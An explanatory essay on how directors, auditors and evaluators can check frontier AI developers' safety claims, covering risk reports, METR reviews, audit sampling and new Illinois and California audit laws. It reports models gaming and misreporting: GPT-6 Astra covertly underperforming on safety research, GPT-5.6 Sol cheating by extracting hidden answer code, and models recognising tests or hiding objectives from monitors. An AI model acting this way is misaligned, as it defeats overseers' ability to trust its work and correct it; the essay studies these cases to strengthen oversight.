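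None of this suggests the claim is false. OpenAI can probably fill most of the blanks from its own files, and a director could ask it to. A blank that managers can't fill is more worrying. A former employee told Obsolete that even from inside the company they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it.

Outside assessors could supply some of the missing information, but they may not be free to publish what they learn. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of four organizations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction matters because staff often know who made a decision when no document records it. Apollo is allowed to say when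 OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

For results that AI systems produce, the record should also give the exact model version, the instructions it received and the person who accepted its work. The question in the last row then becomes whether the company still has that version and could run the test again.

### The case against naming people

Staff may object that a record of names will become a list of people to blame. A tester whose name is on every result has a reason to choose easier tests, or to withhold a worrying result until she is certain of it. Others may compete to be listed as the designer of a successful test and neglect work that helps colleagues but earns no mention. Publishing names could also expose staff to harassment, and would help hackers choose whose accounts to attack.

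The person with the power to block a model may have the most to fear from being named, and naming her could make her more reluctant to say no. Her colleagues will see the lost revenue if she blocks a safe model, but nobody will see the disaster she prevented if she blocks a dangerous one.

These are strong reasons not to publish names, and the public rarely needs to know them. A company could state in its system card that one team built a safeguard, another tested it, and the two report to different executives. It would keep the names private and show them only to directors, or to a regulator with the power to ask for them.

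Inside the company the objection is weaker, because colleagues already blame and credit each other without a record, often wrongly. If the allegation about the Canadian account is true, for example, a written record of the recommendation and of who overrode it would protect the safety team. The company can reduce the remaining harm by filling in most of the record before the test, when nobody knows whether the result will bring credit or blame. It should also promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake that the record reveals. Staff will believe that promise only after seeing the company keep it, so the first records will probably be less candid than later ones.

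## Testing the developer's own safety documents

Knowing who produced a safety result doesn't tell an overseer whether the result supports the developer's conclusion. Developers mostly present their conclusions in system cards and risk reports, which can be long. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages. Few directors will check a whole report, but they can check the handful of claims on which its conclusion depends.

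### How to read a system card or risk report

The reader starts by listing the claims that support the developer's conclusion. For example, "the risk is low" depends on claims such as "the model can't plan an attack" and "if it could, the filter would block the request". Developers sometimes leave these claims unstated, so the reader has to write them out.

The reader notes the evidence for each claim next to it. Some claims will have none, and others will have evidence for something slightly different. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Part of their case was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex plans, and one reason they gave was that people could easily trick it into breaking its rules. METR, a nonprofit that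 tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments, objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that this was barely any evidence about how well the model handles complex tasks.

The reader then asks what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. If the developer would have called the risk low whatever the model scored, the score is not evidence that the risk is low. METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence was critical to its conclusion. A director can ask managers for one sentence per claim, such as "We would have delayed the release if the model had completed more than 5 of the 20 tasks." The answer is most useful if staff wrote it down before the test.

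Finally, the reader compares what the company did with the safety framework in force at the time. The version matters because developers revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its framework since February, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Someone who compared the two reports without reading that list could mistake a changed threshold for a change in the model.

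A company may also have two frameworks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic had supplemented its main framework with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contained nothing binding on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. An overseer should establish which document the state can enforce before relying on a promise in the other.

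METR's 2025 review is a good example of how to record the results. For each major claim, METR rated the reasoning and the information separately and stated whether it agreed. For example, it mostly agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but it found a significant fault in the argument. Separate ratings matter because a developer can reach a correct conclusion through bad reasoning and may reuse that reasoning for a more capable model.

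METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

### A verdict that Anthropic revised

Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would help someone make chemical or biological weapons in its February *Risk Report* (2026). Six months later it retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of weapon, though no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report. Anthropic had discovered that contractors had been using its models without the bioweapon filters for eleven months. The contractors exchanged 133 million messages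 with the models in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A reader in February could have applied the procedure to the claim that filters kept this risk low. The claim depends on the filters catching dangerous requests and on their running wherever people use the models. Developers usually support it with the share of test requests that a filter blocked, but that figure is evidence only that the filters catch dangerous requests. Even if a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it receives, it can't block those from a contractor whose messages never pass through it.

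The second part needs a list of every group with access (including customers, employees and contractors) and the filters that apply to each. Finding a large group without filters would change the conclusion, as it did in August.

The comparison with the framework is harder because Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, understood the new version to mean that existing protections would continue to apply to all of Anthropic's models. A gap that began before February also needs checking against the old version. In both versions, the reader should look for an exception for contractors, who are easier to identify and discipline than the public.

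A director who asked whether the filters ran everywhere might still have been given a wrong answer. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, so its managers could have said yes in good faith. Reading the document carefully would have exposed the assumption, but someone had to check the company's records to find out that it was false.

### How little a favourable report may prove

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. The developer then publishes a favourable report. It would have done so in 95% of cases where the safeguards were adequate, and in 70% of cases where they weren't, because its staff missed the problem or described it too kindly. The chance that the safeguards are inadequate is now:

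(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90 ≈ 16%

The report has therefore lowered the director's doubt by only about 4 percentage points. A reviewer who would pass 20% of inadequate cases would lower it to 5%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 imagined developers, 200 of which have inadequate safeguards. It also includes a reviewer who reads only the developer's document and passes half of the inadequate cases.

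| Source of the favourable verdict | Inadequate cases passed | Adequate cases passed | Chance of inadequate safeguards after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 140 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 16% |
| Reviewer with only the document | 100 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 12% |
| Reviewer who passes 20% of inadequate cases | 40 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 5% |

These inputs are illustrative, and a director who trusts the developer more would choose others. But across a wide range of inputs, a favourable verdict is weak evidence if its author would probably have given it whether or not it was true. Repeating the verdict adds little, because a system card, a blog post and a board paper that all rely on the same test are one piece of evidence.

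An unfavourable self-report is much more informative than a favourable one. With the same inputs, 60 of the 200 developers with inadequate safeguards and 40 of the 800 others would publish one, so a developer that did so would have a 60% chance of having inadequate safeguards, up from 20%. Overseers should take admissions seriously, but if they punish every one, developers will make fewer and favourable reports will become even less informative.

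Admitting mistakes can also make the rest of a document more believable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring overall because Anthropic had disclosed mistakes it did not have to, and because he had expected mistakes at least as bad. He made this conditional on the company not leaving out the worst ones, which a reader can't confirm from the document.

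### Scores for safety frameworks

A safety framework should be read slightly differently, because it contains promises rather than findings. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed attempt so far to score these promises. They scored twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, and for each of the 780 scores they recorded the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A reader who doubts a company's total can therefore check each score behind it.

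Anthropic had the highest total score, 34%, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Such a company would have scored 75% on governance, where other industries offer plenty of examples to copy, and only 39% on analysing risk, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do that well.

Most of the developers scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk against competitors' models, which would let the whole industry's standards slip without any company breaking its promise.

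The study treated board oversight and auditing as separate parts of governance, and concluded that the frameworks largely lacked independent oversight of safety decisions. A company may have a board committee or auditors that its framework leaves out, but outsiders can't hold the company to a promise that appears only in an internal document.

Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a framework it has since replaced. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and says it will work towards having outsiders review the reports publicly. Its safety officer, chief executive, board and Trust can each veto big advances in capability. Mowshowitz regards most of the new framework as a plan rather than a commitment, because Anthropic can change it at any time, and thinks the company broke earlier promises by adopting it. The new framework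 might therefore score better on transparency and worse on firmness.

### Stanford's transparency index

Researchers at Stanford University publish a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 indicators on topics such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rated 13 companies and ranked IBM first. The average score was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. The best companies scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and the worst around 15, according to Stanford University (2025).

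The fall in scores since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the indicators and made several stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges this but still concludes that individual companies became much less transparent. Meta's score, for example, fell from 60 to 31. Rescoring the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators would show how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

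A high score on the index wouldn't mean that a company's models are safe. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which explains the score for each indicator, Anthropic earns a point for naming its web crawler and describing how websites can block it. It gets no point for the size of its training data, because it doesn't disclose it. A company can earn the point for data workers' pay and protections by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. These indicators are fair measures of openness, but they have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

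Anthropic came first in the framework study but only in the middle of the index, alongside Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers suggest that these five companies all have a reason to avoid a low score but little reason to seek a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. An overseer can use the index to find missing information and ask for it, but shouldn't use it to rank companies' safety.

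### METR's review of the August report

In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. According to Mowshowitz, they questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

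METR had seen much more for its 2025 review. Anthropic shared sample data and an internal critique, answered written questions and let METR interview employees. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. With only a document, reviewers can find a contradiction or a weak inference, and METR's staff know enough about Anthropic's models to notice an implausible claim. But they can't tell whether Anthropic ran a test as described, whether the monitoring worked or what the writers left out.

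A developer can unintentionally leave important information out of a safety document. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search of its test runs found three break-ins at other organizations but missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth case. Even a careful reader of the July account could not have discovered that case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, although it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

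Anthropic could also have redacted or vetoed the October review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. This addresses one worry about a veto, that reviewers will soften their findings to get them published.

Another worry is that a company could commission several reviews and publish only the most favourable. If three reviewers make independent mistakes and each would pass 20% of inadequate cases, at least one of them would pass an inadequate case 49% of the time. A director who initially saw a 20% chance that the case was inadequate, and was shown only the favourable review, should then put that chance at about 11%, rather than the 5% that would be right if there had been only one review. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but an overseer should ask any company with a veto how many reviews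 it commissioned.

Reviewers with more access can reach a less favorable conclusion. In November, after assessing a different section with a high level of access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

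### What behavioural tests can't verify

Even a reviewer with every transcript would mostly see how a model behaved. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural evidence can't support some of the most important safety claims. If a model with a hidden objective behaves well whenever it is tested, it leaves the same record as a model without one, so reviewers can't tell the two apart by running more tests of the same kind.

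They accept that behavioural tests work well for other claims. A tester who gets a model to write a working cyberattack has proved that it can, and can measure bias by comparing the model's answers about different groups. They object to relying on these tests to show that something is absent, such as deception or a hidden objective.

Researchers compared 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, asking how much access to a model a checker would need to verify the claims in each, and how much outside evaluators normally get. They call the difference the "audit gap". All seven of their main examples, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, had one. They judged that agreements giving evaluators more access could close the European gap, but that closing California's would require access that no outside evaluator routinely has.

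The word "demands" in Seth and Sankarapu's title is too strong, because SB 53 requires a large developer only to assess catastrophic risk and publish what it finds. A company can do both without proving that its model has no hidden objective. They concede that a company may satisfy the letter of a law by vouching for itself, and that their ratings involve judgement. A director who hears that a model complies with the law may wrongly conclude that someone has ruled out hidden objectives.

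Behavioural tests can be useful even if they cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden objective would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If such a model would recognise every test and always pass, the chance stays at 10%. The value of a behavioural test therefore depends on how often models recognise that they are being tested.

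Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it admits that its measures of whether models recognise them are imperfect.

Well-designed tests can still find behaviour that a model doesn't reveal openly. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and found that it completed about 16% of the hidden requirements when the work looked like capabilities research, but only about 10% when it looked like safety research. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the problem. This is a success for behavioural testing, but OpenAI built the test only after its researchers noticed odd behaviour in their own work, and finding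 one hidden tendency doesn't rule out others.

Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine models' internal activity. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that looks for signs of deception in that activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 9% of the flagged responses would actually be deceptive. A probe that learned from known kinds of deception might also miss a new kind. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone. They propose trying them out under existing voluntary agreements between evaluators and developers, which seems sensible because the results would show whether a legal requirement was worth having.

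### Safety cases as a partial reply

A safety case offers some protection against a misleading test, because the developer can argue that several things would have to go wrong before anyone was hurt. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report has much of this structure. Two of its eight claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that, if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. The claim that such misalignment is very unlikely rests on four lines of argument, including experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained the current ones, and an assessment of how the models behave.

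With the claims laid out like this, a reader can work out how much the conclusion depends on behavioural tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of dangerous misalignment and a 40% chance that the controls would then fail, so the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If the tests prove worthless and the chance of misalignment should have been 15%, the risk rises to 6%. The claims might also fail together, because a model that can fool its testers may also be able to fool its monitors. If that doubles the chance that the controls fail, to 80%, the risk is 12%.

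Seth and Sankarapu see safety cases as a scaffold for evidence from inside models, and already consider them legitimate for narrower claims. But setting out an argument clearly doesn't supply missing evidence. The developer also chooses which claims to include. The seventh of Anthropic's eight claims is that it has considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and no amount of evidence for the others would establish that. Developers' frameworks are especially weak on finding unknown risks, so a board with money for one more check might do better to pay an outsider to look for threats the developer has missed than to commission another test of a familiar one.

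## Auditing whether the controls work

Auditors check whether a company's staff and software do what the company has promised, such as filtering every request. An auditor could have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters by comparing the filters' records with a list of everyone who had access to the models.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to "monitor for attempts to misuse dangerous capabilities", and the board asks an internal auditor whether the company does so. The company and its numbers are invented.

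Almost any activity could count as monitoring, so the auditor needs a more precise criterion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) suggests translating such promises into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. One control in the company's procedures requires a trained reviewer to read every alert from the chemical weapons filter within 24 hours and record a decision.

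Her audit covers every product and every user, including staff and contractors, from January to June. She gets the list of users from the department that issues accounts, because the team running the filter may not know about people whose messages never reach it. The list includes 300 contractors who don't appear in the filter's logs, which is already a serious finding.

The filter raised 12,000 alerts in those six months, too many to check by hand, so she takes a random sample. If staff mishandled a fraction *p* of the alerts and she checks *n* of them, the chance that she sees no mishandled alert is about:

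(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a control fails in 5% of cases, an auditor who checks 25 cases has a 28% chance of finding no failures. She needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Detecting rarer failures takes much larger samples.

| Share of cases where the control fails | Chance that 25 checks find no failure | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |
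| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Even 59 clean checks would show only that a failure rate of 5% or more would probably have been detected. The control could still have failed 4% of the time, in which case staff would have mishandled 480 alerts.

She finds four late reviews, all from weekends, so she draws another 30 weekend alerts and finds eight more. The second sample doesn't measure the failure rate for the whole week, but it helps her find the cause.

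She then interviews the weekend reviewers in private. They tell her they cover two queues at once and close alerts without reading them when the second queue gets long. The records list those alerts as reviewed on time, so sampling timestamps would not have revealed this. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't told senior managers. Others keep quiet because they fear reprisals or because their pay depends on the company's success.

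To test the control directly, she sends 20 requests that she knows the filter will flag, some on a Saturday, and sees what the reviewers do. She also asks whether the control would work if everyone followed it perfectly. If a user could get everything he needed in an hour, a review within 24 hours would often come too late. Auditors call the first check a test of operating effectiveness and the second a test of design effectiveness, and a control can fail either.

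The auditor's report to the board's safety committee rates each problem's severity, explains its likely effect and recommends a fix. It also includes the managers' response, the name of the person responsible and a deadline. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a finding in which a company deleted its records of conversations before investigators could use them. The auditor recommends keeping flagged conversations longer, such as for 90 days.

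In September the managers hire more weekend reviewers and mark the finding as closed. The auditor doesn't accept the hiring as proof, because that would be measuring effort again. She waits until the new staff have handled enough alerts, then checks 59 weekend alerts from after the change and repeats her Saturday test.

### Choices in setting up internal audit

Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper partly to show how internal auditors could provide the assurance that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. They examine what to audit, who should audit it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

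An audit can examine the model, the systems around it or the people who govern it. Auditing the model, for example by checking whether a dangerous-capability test was sound, gets closest to the source of the risk. But it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly as users find new ways around the safeguards. Auditors of the surrounding systems check controls such as access restrictions, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills for this, and the findings last longer. These auditors can establish whether staff would notice someone bypassing a safeguard, but not how often people succeed.

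Governance audits cost the least, and their findings stay current longest. An auditor might read the board's minutes to see whether any release went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. But a company's paperwork can look good even when its controls are bad. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before hackers broke into it in 2017, but its staff had left known security flaws unrepaired.

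Gomez and colleagues see advantages in covering all three. A developer that already pays outsiders to test its models would probably learn most by auditing its systems first, because those tests don't check many everyday controls.

The developer must also decide whether employees or an outside firm will do the audit. Employees know the company and can examine sensitive files without taking them outside, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself impartially. An auditor who has just moved from the safety team may also have to check controls she designed. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it has to learn how the company works, and the company has to share secrets with it.

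Gomez and colleagues prefer a shared arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive files can stay with employees. But each side may assume the other has checked something, so the audit plan should assign every test to a named person. Companies can also change arrangements as they grow. The British bank Monzo went from fully outsourced auditing in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024.

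It is harder to decide how often to audit. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major frontier model releases at roughly 110 days, so three major models could be released between annual audits. Quarterly audits would be more current, but they would take safety staff away from their work for interviews and document requests. After an incident, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, though the findings are less certain.

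For some controls, software can check the records continuously. In the invented audit, a program could examine the timestamps on all 12,000 alerts, so the auditor would not need to sample timestamps. The program would still miss the reviewers who closed alerts without reading them, and someone would have to check that it worked.

Auditors' access to information determines how much they can conclude. Policies and organization charts show what the company intends, and internal procedures show whether a control is well designed. To find out whether staff follow the control, auditors need interviews, incident records and often system logs. Some checks on the model itself require test results or even its weights, the numbers that make it work.

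Giving auditors more access increases the risk of theft or leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce the risk by having auditors work in a secure room, for a limited time, on computers that can't export files. If the developer still refuses access, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what she couldn't check. Directors should look for that phrase, because an auditor who reports no problems may have missed some in the areas she couldn't check.

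### Reviews by outside firms

Homewood and colleagues propose that developers hire outsiders for compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews by 2025. Reviewers need different evidence for an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is enough to control the risk.

No existing type of firm is well suited to the job. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never done a compliance review when the proposal appeared. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of firm, which would cover the gaps in expertise but could blur who is responsible for the verdict.

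The proposal gives the developer a lot of discretion over the review. In the most modest version, an accounting firm looks at high-level documents, the company announces that a review took place, and no finding delays a release. In the most ambitious version, accountants and AI specialists examine every kind of evidence once a year, the public gets a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A company could call either one an independent review, so an overseer who hears that one took place should ask what the reviewers saw and what would have happened if they had found a serious problem.

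### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
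- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks whether the controls work
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that managers fix the problems

The fourth layer could reduce the information lost as reports pass up through a company. Directors would hear from the people who run the controls as well as those who check them, provided managers don't rewrite the reports first. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, so the accord means a bigger change for companies without one.

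The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to National Law Review, it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It doesn't set standards for the tests, define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the results. It also sets no deadline for putting the four layers in place, and leaves open what a committee must do if an auditor finds a serious fault. A company could hire a friendly firm for a week, send its directors a two-page letter and still claim to have complied. The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

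Two signatories have since given outsiders a larger role. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, and METR assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report with a high level of access. Such work may count towards the third layer, which accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor. But assessing a model or a risk report doesn't establish whether staff ran a control every day. The accord doesn't require signatories to publish audits, so any of them could have commissioned one privately.

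### Illinois and California

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later.

The final text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

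The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the method and evidence used, disclose conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

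The audit covers the section of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor could conclude that a developer had complied without checking whether it met the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state. A board that wants this checked should add it to the auditor's contract.

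The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency also get the redacted copy, and the developer may keep the redactions even if they ask to see the report. It must retain the unredacted original for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward. But the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could arrive well after January 2028.

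A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but it could help the Attorney General prove that the company broke its own framework, which does carry a penalty.

California has focused on who is fit to do this work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

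Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as voluntary. An early draft would have encouraged developers to take part by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The official summary of the final law doesn't mention this benefit. Demand for California-approved auditors may instead come from Illinois, where developers will need auditors starting in the month of California's deadline. The Illinois law doesn't require developers to choose a California-approved auditor, but doing so would be an easy way to show that the auditor was competent.

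### Objections, and the replies from financial auditing

Critics object that the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still go easy on a client to be hired again. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. If the client left, a small audit firm with $5 million in revenue would lose 40% of it, while one of the Big Four would lose a negligible share.

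Financial auditors face the same temptation. Homewood and colleagues reply that auditors also need a reputation for honesty, since a company gains little from the approval of a firm nobody trusts. This is only partly convincing, because Arthur Andersen was one of the most respected accounting firms in the world when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

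After Enron and other scandals, American lawmakers required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire and pay a listed company's financial auditor. The lead audit partner must also change every five years, the audit firm can't sell the client many kinds of consulting, and a public body inspects the firm's work. Illinois has no equivalent rules on rotation or inspection, and lets the developer decide who inside the company picks the auditor. A developer's board could adopt the first three rules now, and California's agency might eventually provide something like the inspections.

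The lack of settled standards is a more serious difficulty. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover how to gather evidence, not what a good AI safeguard looks like. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. Lawmakers had already amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, according to The X Radio.

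Financial auditing didn't begin with complete standards either. American auditors had no general duty to watch a company count its inventory until 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported large inventories that didn't exist. This history suggests that auditors can do useful work while they develop their methods. But financial auditors learned from failures that cost investors money, and a failure at a frontier developer could be much worse. For now, auditors should probably concentrate on controls with clear criteria, such as a check that the model on sale is the version staff tested, and state plainly which promises they couldn't assess.

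The hardest objection to answer is that a company can pass an audit with a weak framework. The best framework in the Stelling study earned only about a third of the available marks, yet an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with any of the frameworks. A stricter framework can also make a company look worse. If a developer makes 100 specific promises and has an independent 98% chance of keeping each one, its chance of a perfect audit is 13%. An equally reliable competitor that makes only five promises has a 90% chance.

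A financial auditor checks that a company's accounts are fair, and investors judge whether the business is good. This works because companies prepare their accounts under common rules, so a clean audit means much the same thing at each of them. But each AI developer writes its own safety framework, so clean audits at two developers can mean very different things.

Audits can still help improve a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues want reviewers to list the commitments that were too vague to check, and the Illinois auditor must recommend improvements where a developer has materially departed from the rules. Directors can tell managers to rewrite the vague commitments before the next audit, and can commission a separate review of whether the framework is strong enough. Regulators who compare developers should read each audit alongside the framework it used, and shouldn't reward a company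 for complying with a framework it made easy to meet.

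## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. An auditor checks a company against its promises, so she has little reason to look for risks they don't mention. An embedded evaluator has more freedom to investigate the problems she finds. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators as part of his call for AI companies to slow down. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

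Most outside evaluators have worked remotely. The developer gives them access to a finished or nearly finished model, sometimes for less than a week, and they report what it can do.

### What tests of a finished model miss

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, illustrates how little such a test can settle. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

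METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research.

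METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol misbehaving and shared the incidents, since this suggested the company would also notice something worse. A later model with a cleaner record might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that telling the two apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

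A training run may contain evidence that is missing from the finished model. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend and hides its intentions or abilities. Halfway through training, a model might reason openly about gaming its training. If that reasoning is gone by the end, the model may have lost the tendency or learned not to show it. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

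Under one proposal, outside evaluators could examine three kinds of evidence. They could test earlier versions of the model to see whether a worrying tendency appeared and then vanished. They could inspect the training data and the tasks the model practised on to see whether the developer had rewarded that tendency. They could also review a log of the problems staff noticed during training and how staff responded.

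The log of repairs matters because an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell how many repairs were made, and repairs that are each sensible can together teach a model to hide things. If each repair has an independent 10% chance of concealing a problem instead of removing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten repairs concealed something.

Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to allow them. But it plausibly argues that evaluators needn't delay the release, because they can work during training.

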